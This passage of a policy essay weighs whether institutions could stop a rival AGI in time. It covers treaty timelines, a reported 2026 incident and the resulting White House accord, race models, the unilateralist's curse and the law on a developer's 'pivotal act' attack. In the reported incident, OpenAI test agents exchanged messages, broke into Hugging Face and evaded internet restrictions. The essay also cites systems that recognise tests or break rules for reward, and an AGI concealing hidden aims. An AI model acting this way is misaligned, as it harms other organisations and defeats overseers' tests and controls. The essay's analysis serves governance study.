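The official dates support Belfield on his three examples: the Biological Weapons Convention, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The table adds two other treaties for comparison.

| Agreement | Proposal or first talks | Signed | In force | Start to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
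| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3 years 8 months |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year |

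His examples are less helpful for a treaty that depends on inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Under SALT I, each side watched the other's missiles with its own satellites. Inspectors did visit missile bases under New START, but its negotiators borrowed heavily from a 1991 treaty that had taken nine years to negotiate.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is probably a better guide. It was the first treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites on a large scale, and negotiations took six years, including more than a year when the Soviets had walked out. Inspecting data centres would also be new, so a halt to AI development could easily take longer than Belfield's five years. Enforcement adds more time. New START gave the United States and Russia seven years after it took effect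 to meet its limits.

States can move quickly at the end of a long negotiation. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they avoided their main dispute, over inspections, by leaving out underground tests. Governments that want a quick agreement on AI might also ban only what they can detect without inspections.

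The main failure came when the United States had plenty of time. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The world had already seen what the bomb could do, and no other country had one. The Soviet Union objected to inspections and to letting the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A longer lead would not have helped much, because the two governments wanted incompatible things.

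### How long a lead might last

Nobody can measure the lead time for a technology that does not exist yet, but the gaps between current models give a rough idea. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

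The leading companies are often even closer to each other. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at or near the top of most comparisons for about a year after its release in March 2023. By 2026, first place could change within weeks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for the lead on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability on 7 September, and by 29 September a newer Anthropic model led alone.

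These gaps could understate a developer's lead, because they compare only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much better model that it has not released. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of released ones, which they could not do if a developer kept its AGI private.

They could also overstate the lead time. A thief who copied the AGI's weights would end it in a day. Even without theft, it ends as soon as a rival can cause a catastrophe, which may happen before the rival matches the developer's system. A developer that uses its AGI to speed up its own research may therefore move far ahead of its competitors without gaining any lead time, because they will still reach the dangerous level on the same date.

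Four months is therefore a cautious assumption about the lead time, not a forecast. The longest interval Yudkowsky mentions in *AGI Ruin* is three years, which is a reasonable high-end assumption.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Critch expects evidence to move outsiders, while Wentworth predicted that governments would ignore it, as they had ignored the danger of gain-of-function research. The events of 2026 tested both views, although the evidence came from an accident rather than a developer's demonstration.

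The American government was already paying some attention. Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises it as an attempt to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. The order called for federal agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent account on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

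The companies reacted first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during their own tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay of 12 September, and several other chief executives endorsed it within days.

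LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill. According to the report's unnamed sources, the senators' main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. If so, the resignation did more to persuade them than the technical evidence. Critch's plan relies on showing people what AI systems can do, but outsiders may take more notice when insiders make personal sacrifices.

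Trump was not persuaded, and by 14 September he had rejected calls for guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a separate bill. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of legislation before the November elections as "essentially shut".

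By 25 September OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training. Other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer. A commenter on Critch's essay had predicted that states would respond more strongly to a threat against themselves than to one against their citizens. The probing was a mild threat against a state, and the response came within days.

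### The White House accord

On 29 September, 71 days after OpenAI traced the breach to its agents, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company promised four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems.
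- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes any problems.

MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. The signatories acknowledged that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD among several other leaders who came to the White House but didn't sign.

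On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The task force's 120-day working period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, so its report is due in mid-February 2027.

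The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force plans a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and other failures. One of the questions in its charter is whether the law should require these warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

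The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits. Its prosecutors can compel people to obey the law, which the White House group cannot do, but their main targets are foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. A company that lawfully trains a dangerous model does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

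The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim for the board committees to meet by that same January date.

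### Fast, but voluntary

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute views these events favourably. He argues in Townhall that the accord "beats years of rulemaking" by agencies that work far more slowly than AI develops. He has a point about speed. The EU's AI Act came into force more than three years after its first draft, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years after that.

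He also overstates the accord when he says each developer agreed to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories. The text requires only a partnership with an independent auditor or evaluator. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem during training that an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define what counts as safety. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

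The critics' point matters more to whether institutions can stop a rival, because the companies that most need restraining would be the least likely to accept it. A company that wants to keep training a dangerous model can leave the accord, and a company that never signed isn't bound by it.

The speed is also less impressive over the whole sequence. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. METR's independent account came 37 days later, and the accord 34 days after that. If the companies meet their first deadline, the auditors will be in place 93 days after the accord, which makes 173 days in total, or nearly six months. Even then, nobody outside the companies will have gained the power to stop a training run. With a lead time of four months, even the voluntary auditors would have arrived too late.

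But Wentworth's prediction that governments would ignore the evidence did not come true either. The breach and the warnings that followed helped make AI a major issue in the elections of 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll doesn't separate worries about rogue AI from worries about data centres near voters' homes. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

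The new majority may still struggle to pass legislation. As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

Trump could also veto whatever they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans support some proposals, but it would be unusual for 11 senators to vote against their own party's president.

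Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes this obstacle because it expects the threat of a veto to keep legislation narrow. The obstacle also weakens Critch's proposal, because one unconvinced person with a veto can block action even after the evidence has persuaded voters, hundreds of legislators and the companies themselves.

Members of the House have at least tried to speed up the first task, noticing a problem. A new caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties plans to act as a rapid-response group. After an incident, it would use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what went wrong and advise Congress. The caucus has no enforcement power, but its work might let Congress start its next debate with a shared account of the facts.

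### What could happen in 4, 12 and 36 months

Suppose a developer finishes a safe AGI on 1 January 2027 and takes its evidence to the authorities that day. A four-month lead would end on 1 May 2027, a 12-month lead at the start of 2028, and a 36-month lead at the start of 2030. The entries below are estimates based on existing powers and the treaties described earlier.

| Instrument | 4 months | 12 months | 36 months |
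|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a cloud supplier, or an emergency court order | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Chip export controls | In force, with little effect on chips already delivered | Begin to weaken a foreign project | Substantial effect, apart from smuggling |
| EU action against a model on its market | Inquiry under way | Restriction or withdrawal possible | Likely to be complete |
| New federal power to halt training | Only after a severe shock | Needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote | Possible under the next president |
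| US–China limits without inspectors | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible at the pace of SALT I |
| US–China limits with inspectors at work | No | No | Only with a very fast negotiation |

With four months, officials can use only the powers they already have. The task force would deliver its report in February, and the signatories' auditors would have been at work for a few months. A warning could go to Beijing through the new incident channel. None of this would force a company with its own data centres to stop. Congress can legislate that quickly, as it did in 2001, when the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the 11 September attacks. But thousands of people had just died, and legislators had little time to read the bill. The case for direct action is strongest on this timeline, especially against a foreign project.

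Twelve months would be enough for the slower existing remedies, such as an EU evaluation or the purchase of a willing rival. Congress could pass a narrow law if Trump changed his mind. American states might move faster, and Lau and colleagues count six more states where Democrats have just taken full control of the government.

With 36 months, the obstacle in the White House may disappear, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. A new president would have almost a year to sign a law and set up an agency to apply it. A treaty is harder, since SALT I took 30 months to negotiate, which would leave six for enforcement, and the Biological Weapons Convention took 44 months to reach signature. MIRI's technical governance team expects inspectors to need up to two years to find the smallest illegal clusters of chips. To finish that search within 36 months, the United States and China would have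 to sign within 12, as the United States and Russia did with New START. But inspectors would find the largest data centres almost at once, so a treaty signed later could still stop the biggest projects.

These columns also apply to a developer with a short lead and a long warning. Institutions have the same 36 months if they get 32 months of warning before a four-month lead, provided they use the warning. The breach of Hugging Face could be the start of that warning. If Congress created a power in 2027 to halt dangerous training, a developer that finished its AGI in 2029 would not have to wait for a new law. Officials would need only the time to examine the evidence and give the order.

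The Cato Institute would require officials to convince a judge first, so that no president could use the power to close a company he disliked. It accepts that this would slow the response but notes that courts can expedite urgent cases. An expedited hearing might take days or weeks, which would fit within a four-month lead if the rival were an American company.

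## The dangers of planning an attack and of carrying it out

Courts and officials may be too slow to stop a rival, but an attack could do more harm than the rival would have done. In the earlier calculation, the choice depended heavily on the chance that the attack itself would cause a catastrophe. The directors may misjudge the need for an attack, their AGI may be less safe than they think, or another state may retaliate. Planning an attack can also do harm years in advance, even if nobody ever orders it.

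### What the plan does to the company

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch points out that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force must hire staff who will at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects these people to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then stop wanting to work with the company. This would also make the company's other options harder to pursue, because a regulator is less likely to believe evidence from a company it distrusts.

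He expects the hostility to spread inside the company too. A handful of founders can maintain an "us against the world" attitude, but a large staff can't, especially when people keep arriving from other companies and leaving for them. If a new employee questions the plan, colleagues may start to wonder whether that person will betray it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that the chief executive has reason to worry about theft. An engineer who would break into other companies for the greater good might also decide that the greater good requires using the AGI against the employer, and leave with it on a thumb drive.

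If the team gets a powerful system, its staff will have spent years preparing to use it. Critch expects them to feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. That pressure would make it harder to judge whether the attack is still necessary.

Critch offers no cases to support these predictions. Armies and intelligence agencies also recruit people for hostile work, and many keep their allies and their discipline. But they have legal authority, and everyone knows they exist. A company would have to hide its plan from most recruits or choose recruits who approve of it.

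Critch also expects departing staff to tell competitors about the plan, who would then have reason to hurry. They would want to keep some control over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about safety. They might also fear for their lives, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Some might prepare their own attack.

Even jokes about an attack can add to the danger. Critch has often met people at events who say that some laboratory should melt the chip factories as soon as it has an AGI, but who take it back when he presses them. A competitor who hears the remark second-hand can't question the speaker and may take it seriously.

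The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that competitors weren't already racing as hard as they could. If so, these dangers matter more, because companies that sometimes stop for safety could be frightened into carrying on.

### Why hostility makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

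A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But with *n* equal teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The team stops cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/*µ*, equals the loss, 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

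With two teams and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent at full enmity, 50 per cent when enmity (*e*) is 0.5, and zero when it is 0.25. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is 90 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, since the scale is arbitrary. But lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model that Armstrong and colleagues solve, and they recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

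A developer that plans to destroy its rivals moves *e* in the opposite direction. The developer may feel no hostility towards them, but in the model each team's precautions depend on how bad it would find another team's victory.

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows how the plan could change a rival's decision. Each of two laboratories values a catastrophe at 0, its own win at 1, and the other's safe win at *v*, which corresponds to 1 − *e*. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each wins half the time. If only one rushes, the risk is 30 per cent and that laboratory wins 80 per cent of the time. If both rush, the risk is 50 per cent and each again wins half the time.

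With *v* = 0.6, a careful laboratory facing a careful rival expects 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72. If it rushed, it would expect only 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.64. If the winner is going to destroy the loser, *v* might fall to 0.1. The table shows what one laboratory expects in each case.

| What the laboratories do | Loser survives (*v* = 0.6) | Winner destroys loser (*v* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
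| Both are careful | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| This laboratory rushes alone | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| The other laboratory rushes alone | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Both rush | 0.40 | 0.28 |

If the loser survives, a laboratory does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Rushing becomes the better choice, again whatever the other does, if the winner destroys the loser. Both then rush and end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. The risk of catastrophe rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although the technology is the same. The change happens when *v* is about 0.35.

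Economists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who want their country to race see the situation this way. It disputes their view, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The example suggests that this view can be wrong today and become right if competitors start to expect an attack.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants reacted to their opponent's previous choice and to their own position, and that those who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. The rivals of a developer with a safe AGI are losing by definition. But the participants were playing a game, so we can't infer from the experiment how strong the effect would be in a real laboratory.

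A plan of attack may also remove a reason to stay out of the race. *Claim*, a forum post about whether credible plans for a pivotal act encourage racing, compares a world in which the winner controls all later AI development with one in which both competitors launch a system. The author used a computer program for the algebra and did not check the results carefully, but simple numbers can illustrate the idea.

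Suppose that each launch has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that *v* is 0.6, and that one laboratory has already decided to go ahead. If a second laboratory stays out, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If it joins with an even chance of winning, and the winner will stop the loser, there is still only one launch, and its expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If neither will stop the other, both systems are launched and both have to be safe, which has a probability of 0.49. The expected payoff from joining is then 0.49 × 0.8, or about 0.39, so the second laboratory does better by staying out.

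The same numbers also give a reason for a pivotal act. If both laboratories will race anyway, the world faces a 30 per cent risk if the winner stops the loser and a 51 per cent risk if both launch. So a plan to stop the others does most harm when they might still have held back.

### Secrecy, promises and the reaction of governments

A defender of direct action can reply that competitors react only to plans they suspect. In the laboratory example, a rival that sees a 30 per cent chance of an attack would put *v* at 0.45 and stay careful. It would start to rush only if it thought the chance was about 50 per cent. A developer that kept its plan secret could avoid most of this harm.

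Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when the teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams at full enmity and *µ* = 1, the risk is 50 per cent without this knowledge and 67 per cent when both teams have all of it. A leader that can see a competitor close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

But they also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. We would expect this if each firm needs some evidence that the other has slowed down too.

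The developer would also have to keep the secret for years, despite the staff turnover that worries Critch. If it came out, competitors would have good reason to doubt whatever the developer told them next.

The developer could instead try to raise *v* with a promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a commitment by companies to share their extraordinary profits. If losers receive part of the winnings, they have less reason to cut corners on safety. Companies can put a promise to share profits into a contract and sue each other for breaking it. A promise not to attack is harder to believe, because a company that attacked successfully might be too powerful for any court to punish.

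The two replies also conflict. To make a promise credible, a developer has to show outsiders what it has and what it intends, which it can't do while keeping its plan secret.

Governments could react to a known plan more violently than companies. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a state would attack to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity".

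The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) goes further and warns that the mere perception of a rival's progress could trigger a strike, but does not demonstrate this.

If a plan of attack became known, it would weaken both reasons for doubt. Officials who think superintelligence is science fiction can still understand a threat to their country's data centres, and a company making such a threat would no longer look harmless. Governments that already rely on the threat of sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have a reason to carry out that threat sooner.

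A competitor might also attack the developer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that a military or terrorist organisation in such a race might use its own AI in a desperate attempt to overthrow the others by force.

### The most optimistic judge decides

Even if the plan stays secret, the directors have to be right that the attack would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning groups take harmful actions too often when each can act alone. They imagine twenty countries, any of which could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic country thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, which affects all the others.

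Suppose that several unselfish, unbiased groups are each deciding whether to take an action whose true value is −1, meaning that it does more harm than good. Each group estimates the value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and acts if its estimate is above zero. One group alone would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. With four independent groups, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84<sup>4</sup>, or about 50 per cent.

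A group that understands the problem should demand stronger evidence before it acts, because its choice makes a difference only if every other group that could have acted has considered acting and declined. In a version of the model where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, each of two groups should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

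One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples resembles the reasoning behind direct action. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb justified speaking, and he set the British bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His case shows how fear of a rival can lead a conscientious person to start something dangerous, though they don't claim that he was wrong to speak.

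If only one developer has a safe AGI, the curse disappears in the arithmetic, leaving the 16 per cent chance that a single group makes a mistake. This is a fair defence of direct action, and it works best if the developer got its AGI unexpectedly and had never planned an attack.

The defence is weaker if the developer prepared in advance. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups lack the means to do something because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped developing them. Suppose four companies each decide years ahead whether to prepare an attack, and any company that prepares one carries it out. There may be only one company able to attack at the end, but the chance that somebody wrongly attacks is still about 50 per cent. Hiring makes this worse because, as Critch points out, people who object to the plan won't take the job.

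They suggest, as one remedy, deferring to existing laws and customs where these prevent any one group from deciding alone. This would usually rule out direct action. But they admit that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the country most in favor of an action will permit it.

The curse also affects the institutional route, because a veto lets the most pessimistic party decide. Suppose a treaty would be worth +1 and four governments with vetoes judge it with the same errors as before. The chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again about 50 per cent. The curse is therefore a reason to worry about treaties that require consensus as well as about a developer acting alone.

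*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection. It starts from Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons.

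Ellsberg is also a poor model for an attacker. He gave the public information, let them decide what to do about it, and stood trial. A developer that destroys its rivals' hardware makes the decision itself, and people who disagree can't undo it by objecting.

### Trusting the AGI with an attack

If an AGI only gives advice, its mistakes do damage only if somebody acts on them. In an attack, the AGI would act directly on thousands of computers that its developers had never seen, faster than they could follow. It would have to distinguish a rival's computers from a hospital's, stop when its developers told it to, and give up the access it had gained. If it had hidden aims, its developers would have given it access to other people's computers and a reason to conceal what it was doing.

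The developer would also have to train the AGI to break into computers without permission, or at least not to refuse. If an AGI is trained never to do this, any intrusion is a simple warning sign that something has gone wrong. The developer would lose that sign and would have to trust the AGI to judge which intrusions the developer really wants.

Passing tests may not justify that trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a system's behaviour, and that many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Today's most advanced systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

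Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that an AGI is safe if the AGI can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers see a 30 per cent chance that their AGI has hidden aims, and that a safe AGI would pass their tests 99 per cent of the time. If an AGI with hidden aims would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of hidden aims to about 4 per cent. If it recognises the tests and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 28 per cent. The engineers see the same result in both cases and may not know which case they are in.

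By 2026 researchers had evidence of AI systems exceeding the limits of a task. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by METR, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that some systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. These systems were not AGIs, and nobody had judged them safe enough to carry out an attack, so a carefully aligned AGI might behave much better. But their developers intended to confine them, whereas an attack would require an AGI to operate in other people's systems.

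Success could also make a developer overconfident. Rendall and colleagues fear that if people seem to have aligned an AGI, companies and governments will become complacent, as they have about nuclear deterrence because it hasn't failed yet. They add that an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A developer with a four-month lead has a further motive to trust its tests, because each week it spends doubting them shortens its lead.

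Outside experts could check whether the AGI is safe before an attack. But the developer would have to tell them what the AGI was for, since a system that is safe enough to advise a ministry may not be safe enough to attack other projects. The experts might then refuse to help, or they might report the plan.

### What the law would make of an attack

In most countries a cyberattack on a rival would be a serious crime. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally damaging other people's computers without authorisation. A first offence can bring ten years in prison, and an attack that recklessly causes a death can bring a life sentence. British law also allows life imprisonment in the worst cases. Sending machines to destroy hardware would break ordinary laws against destroying property.

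The directors couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the AGI, because they gave the order. They might commit a crime before the attack. American law punishes an agreement to commit an offence as conspiracy, usually once somebody takes a step towards carrying it out. Discussing whether an attack could ever be justified wouldn't be conspiracy, but directors who agreed on an attack and ordered the software for it would be in real danger of prosecution.

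Some forcible shutdowns in Critch's sense might be legal. For example, publishing a flood of machine-written articles demanding a competitor's closure may break no law if the articles contain no fraud or defamation. But threatening to destroy the competitor's data unless it closes could count as extortion.

A developer working under an American police or intelligence agency might have a defence in an American court, because the American statute exempts those agencies' lawfully authorised work. The developer would have no defence in a Chinese court if the computers were in China.

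Government approval would also turn a company's crime into a dispute between states. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, and doesn't directly bind companies. But if a government directs a company's attack, or adopts it afterwards, the attack counts as the government's act under international law. Many states and lawyers accept that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does as much damage as a conventional weapon would, but they disagree about attacks that only delete data. The target might respond before these legal questions were settled, especially if it couldn't tell whether the company had acted alone.

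The developer's best legal argument would be necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Courts generally ask whether the danger was imminent, whether the person had a lawful alternative, and whether the act did less harm than it prevented. Human extinction would be a far greater harm than the destruction of computers. But the developer would have only a forecast as evidence that extinction was imminent, and would also have to prove that no official or court could have helped.

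American courts have been strict in requiring defendants who claim necessity to show that they had no lawful alternative. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador claimed necessity. The appeals court rejected the defence, partly because Congress could always have changed the policy. The ruling covered protests, which prevent harm only indirectly, and a developer could argue that its attack would stop the rival directly. But a developer that attacked because it expected Congress to do nothing would be making much the same argument that the court rejected. The US Supreme Court has also questioned whether federal judges may allow the defence where Congress hasn't provided for it.

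If the attack killed people, a defence of necessity would be even harder to argue. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, although they would probably have died otherwise.

States have their own version of the defence, which requires a grave and imminent danger and no other way to avert it. It can't excuse an unlawful use of force. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that ecological dangers justified abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The court found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. But it added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. A state with overwhelming evidence about a rival's AGI could use that reasoning to defend a measure short of force.

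Necessity would therefore be most plausible, and the practical case for direct action strongest, if a catastrophe were days away, the developer could prove it, and every official had already refused to act. A plan made years earlier fits these conditions poorly, because the developer would have had years to try lawful means.

The directors could face prison even if their attack had saved the world. Perhaps nobody would imprison them if everyone could see what they had prevented, but a successful attack destroys much of the evidence that it was needed, since the rival's AGI never gets built. An American president could pardon the directors for federal crimes, but not for crimes under state or foreign law.

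### Soares's answer to the charge of seizing the future

If the attack worked, a few people would control the only AGI and decide who else could build one. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such an advantage could replace a world of independent countries with a hierarchy under itself. A company would have even less claim to rule, since no public had chosen its directors.

Soares responds to this charge in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes, and he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since he sees no such collaboration, he thinks the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is able to do it. In his view, that group should first ensure that nobody can destroy the world with AGI, then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for people's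 moral views to develop.

He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place for the next two thousand years. A group that imposed today's values, including its own, would make the same mistake. For this reason he also rejects an immediate worldwide vote that would settle everything permanently. He thinks the group can avoid most of this problem by making no lasting decisions until it has ended the emergency.

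Soares gives several reasons to expect the group to behave well. Without the threat of extinction, people could take as long as they needed to find a good process, and scientists have a good record of solving hard problems when they have time. He thinks that anyone who solves alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to want to give the decision back. He also says that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are already trying to avoid imposing their own values.

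This is a sincere answer to the fear that the attackers want to rule, but it relies on their character, and nothing in the essay would bind them to hand back any power they took. The researchers Soares knows may not be in charge by then. A company's board might control the AGI, or a government might have seized it. Solving a technical problem shows that people are clever and careful, which is weak evidence about how they would use power that nobody could take from them.

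The holders would also have reasons to delay giving up control. They would decide when the emergency was over, and it might never clearly end, because somebody could always try to build another AGI. Any successor would need the same means of stopping new projects, so the holders would have to find one they trusted. They might also go to prison after stepping down, a fear that has led dictators to cling to power.

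The group that chooses the process influences the result, because a vote of all adults, a council of governments and a panel of philosophers would probably reach different conclusions. Soares could fairly reply that any way of surviving AGI involves such a choice, but under a treaty many governments would make it together.

A developer could make its promise to hand over control more credible before it acted. It could publish the conditions for the handover, or build the AGI to stop taking the developer's orders on a fixed date. It could also give several governments a share of control, so that the AGI does nothing drastic without their agreement. Outsiders would have to inspect these arrangements before believing in them, so they would learn of the plan while they could still object. Governments with a real share of control could also forbid the attack.
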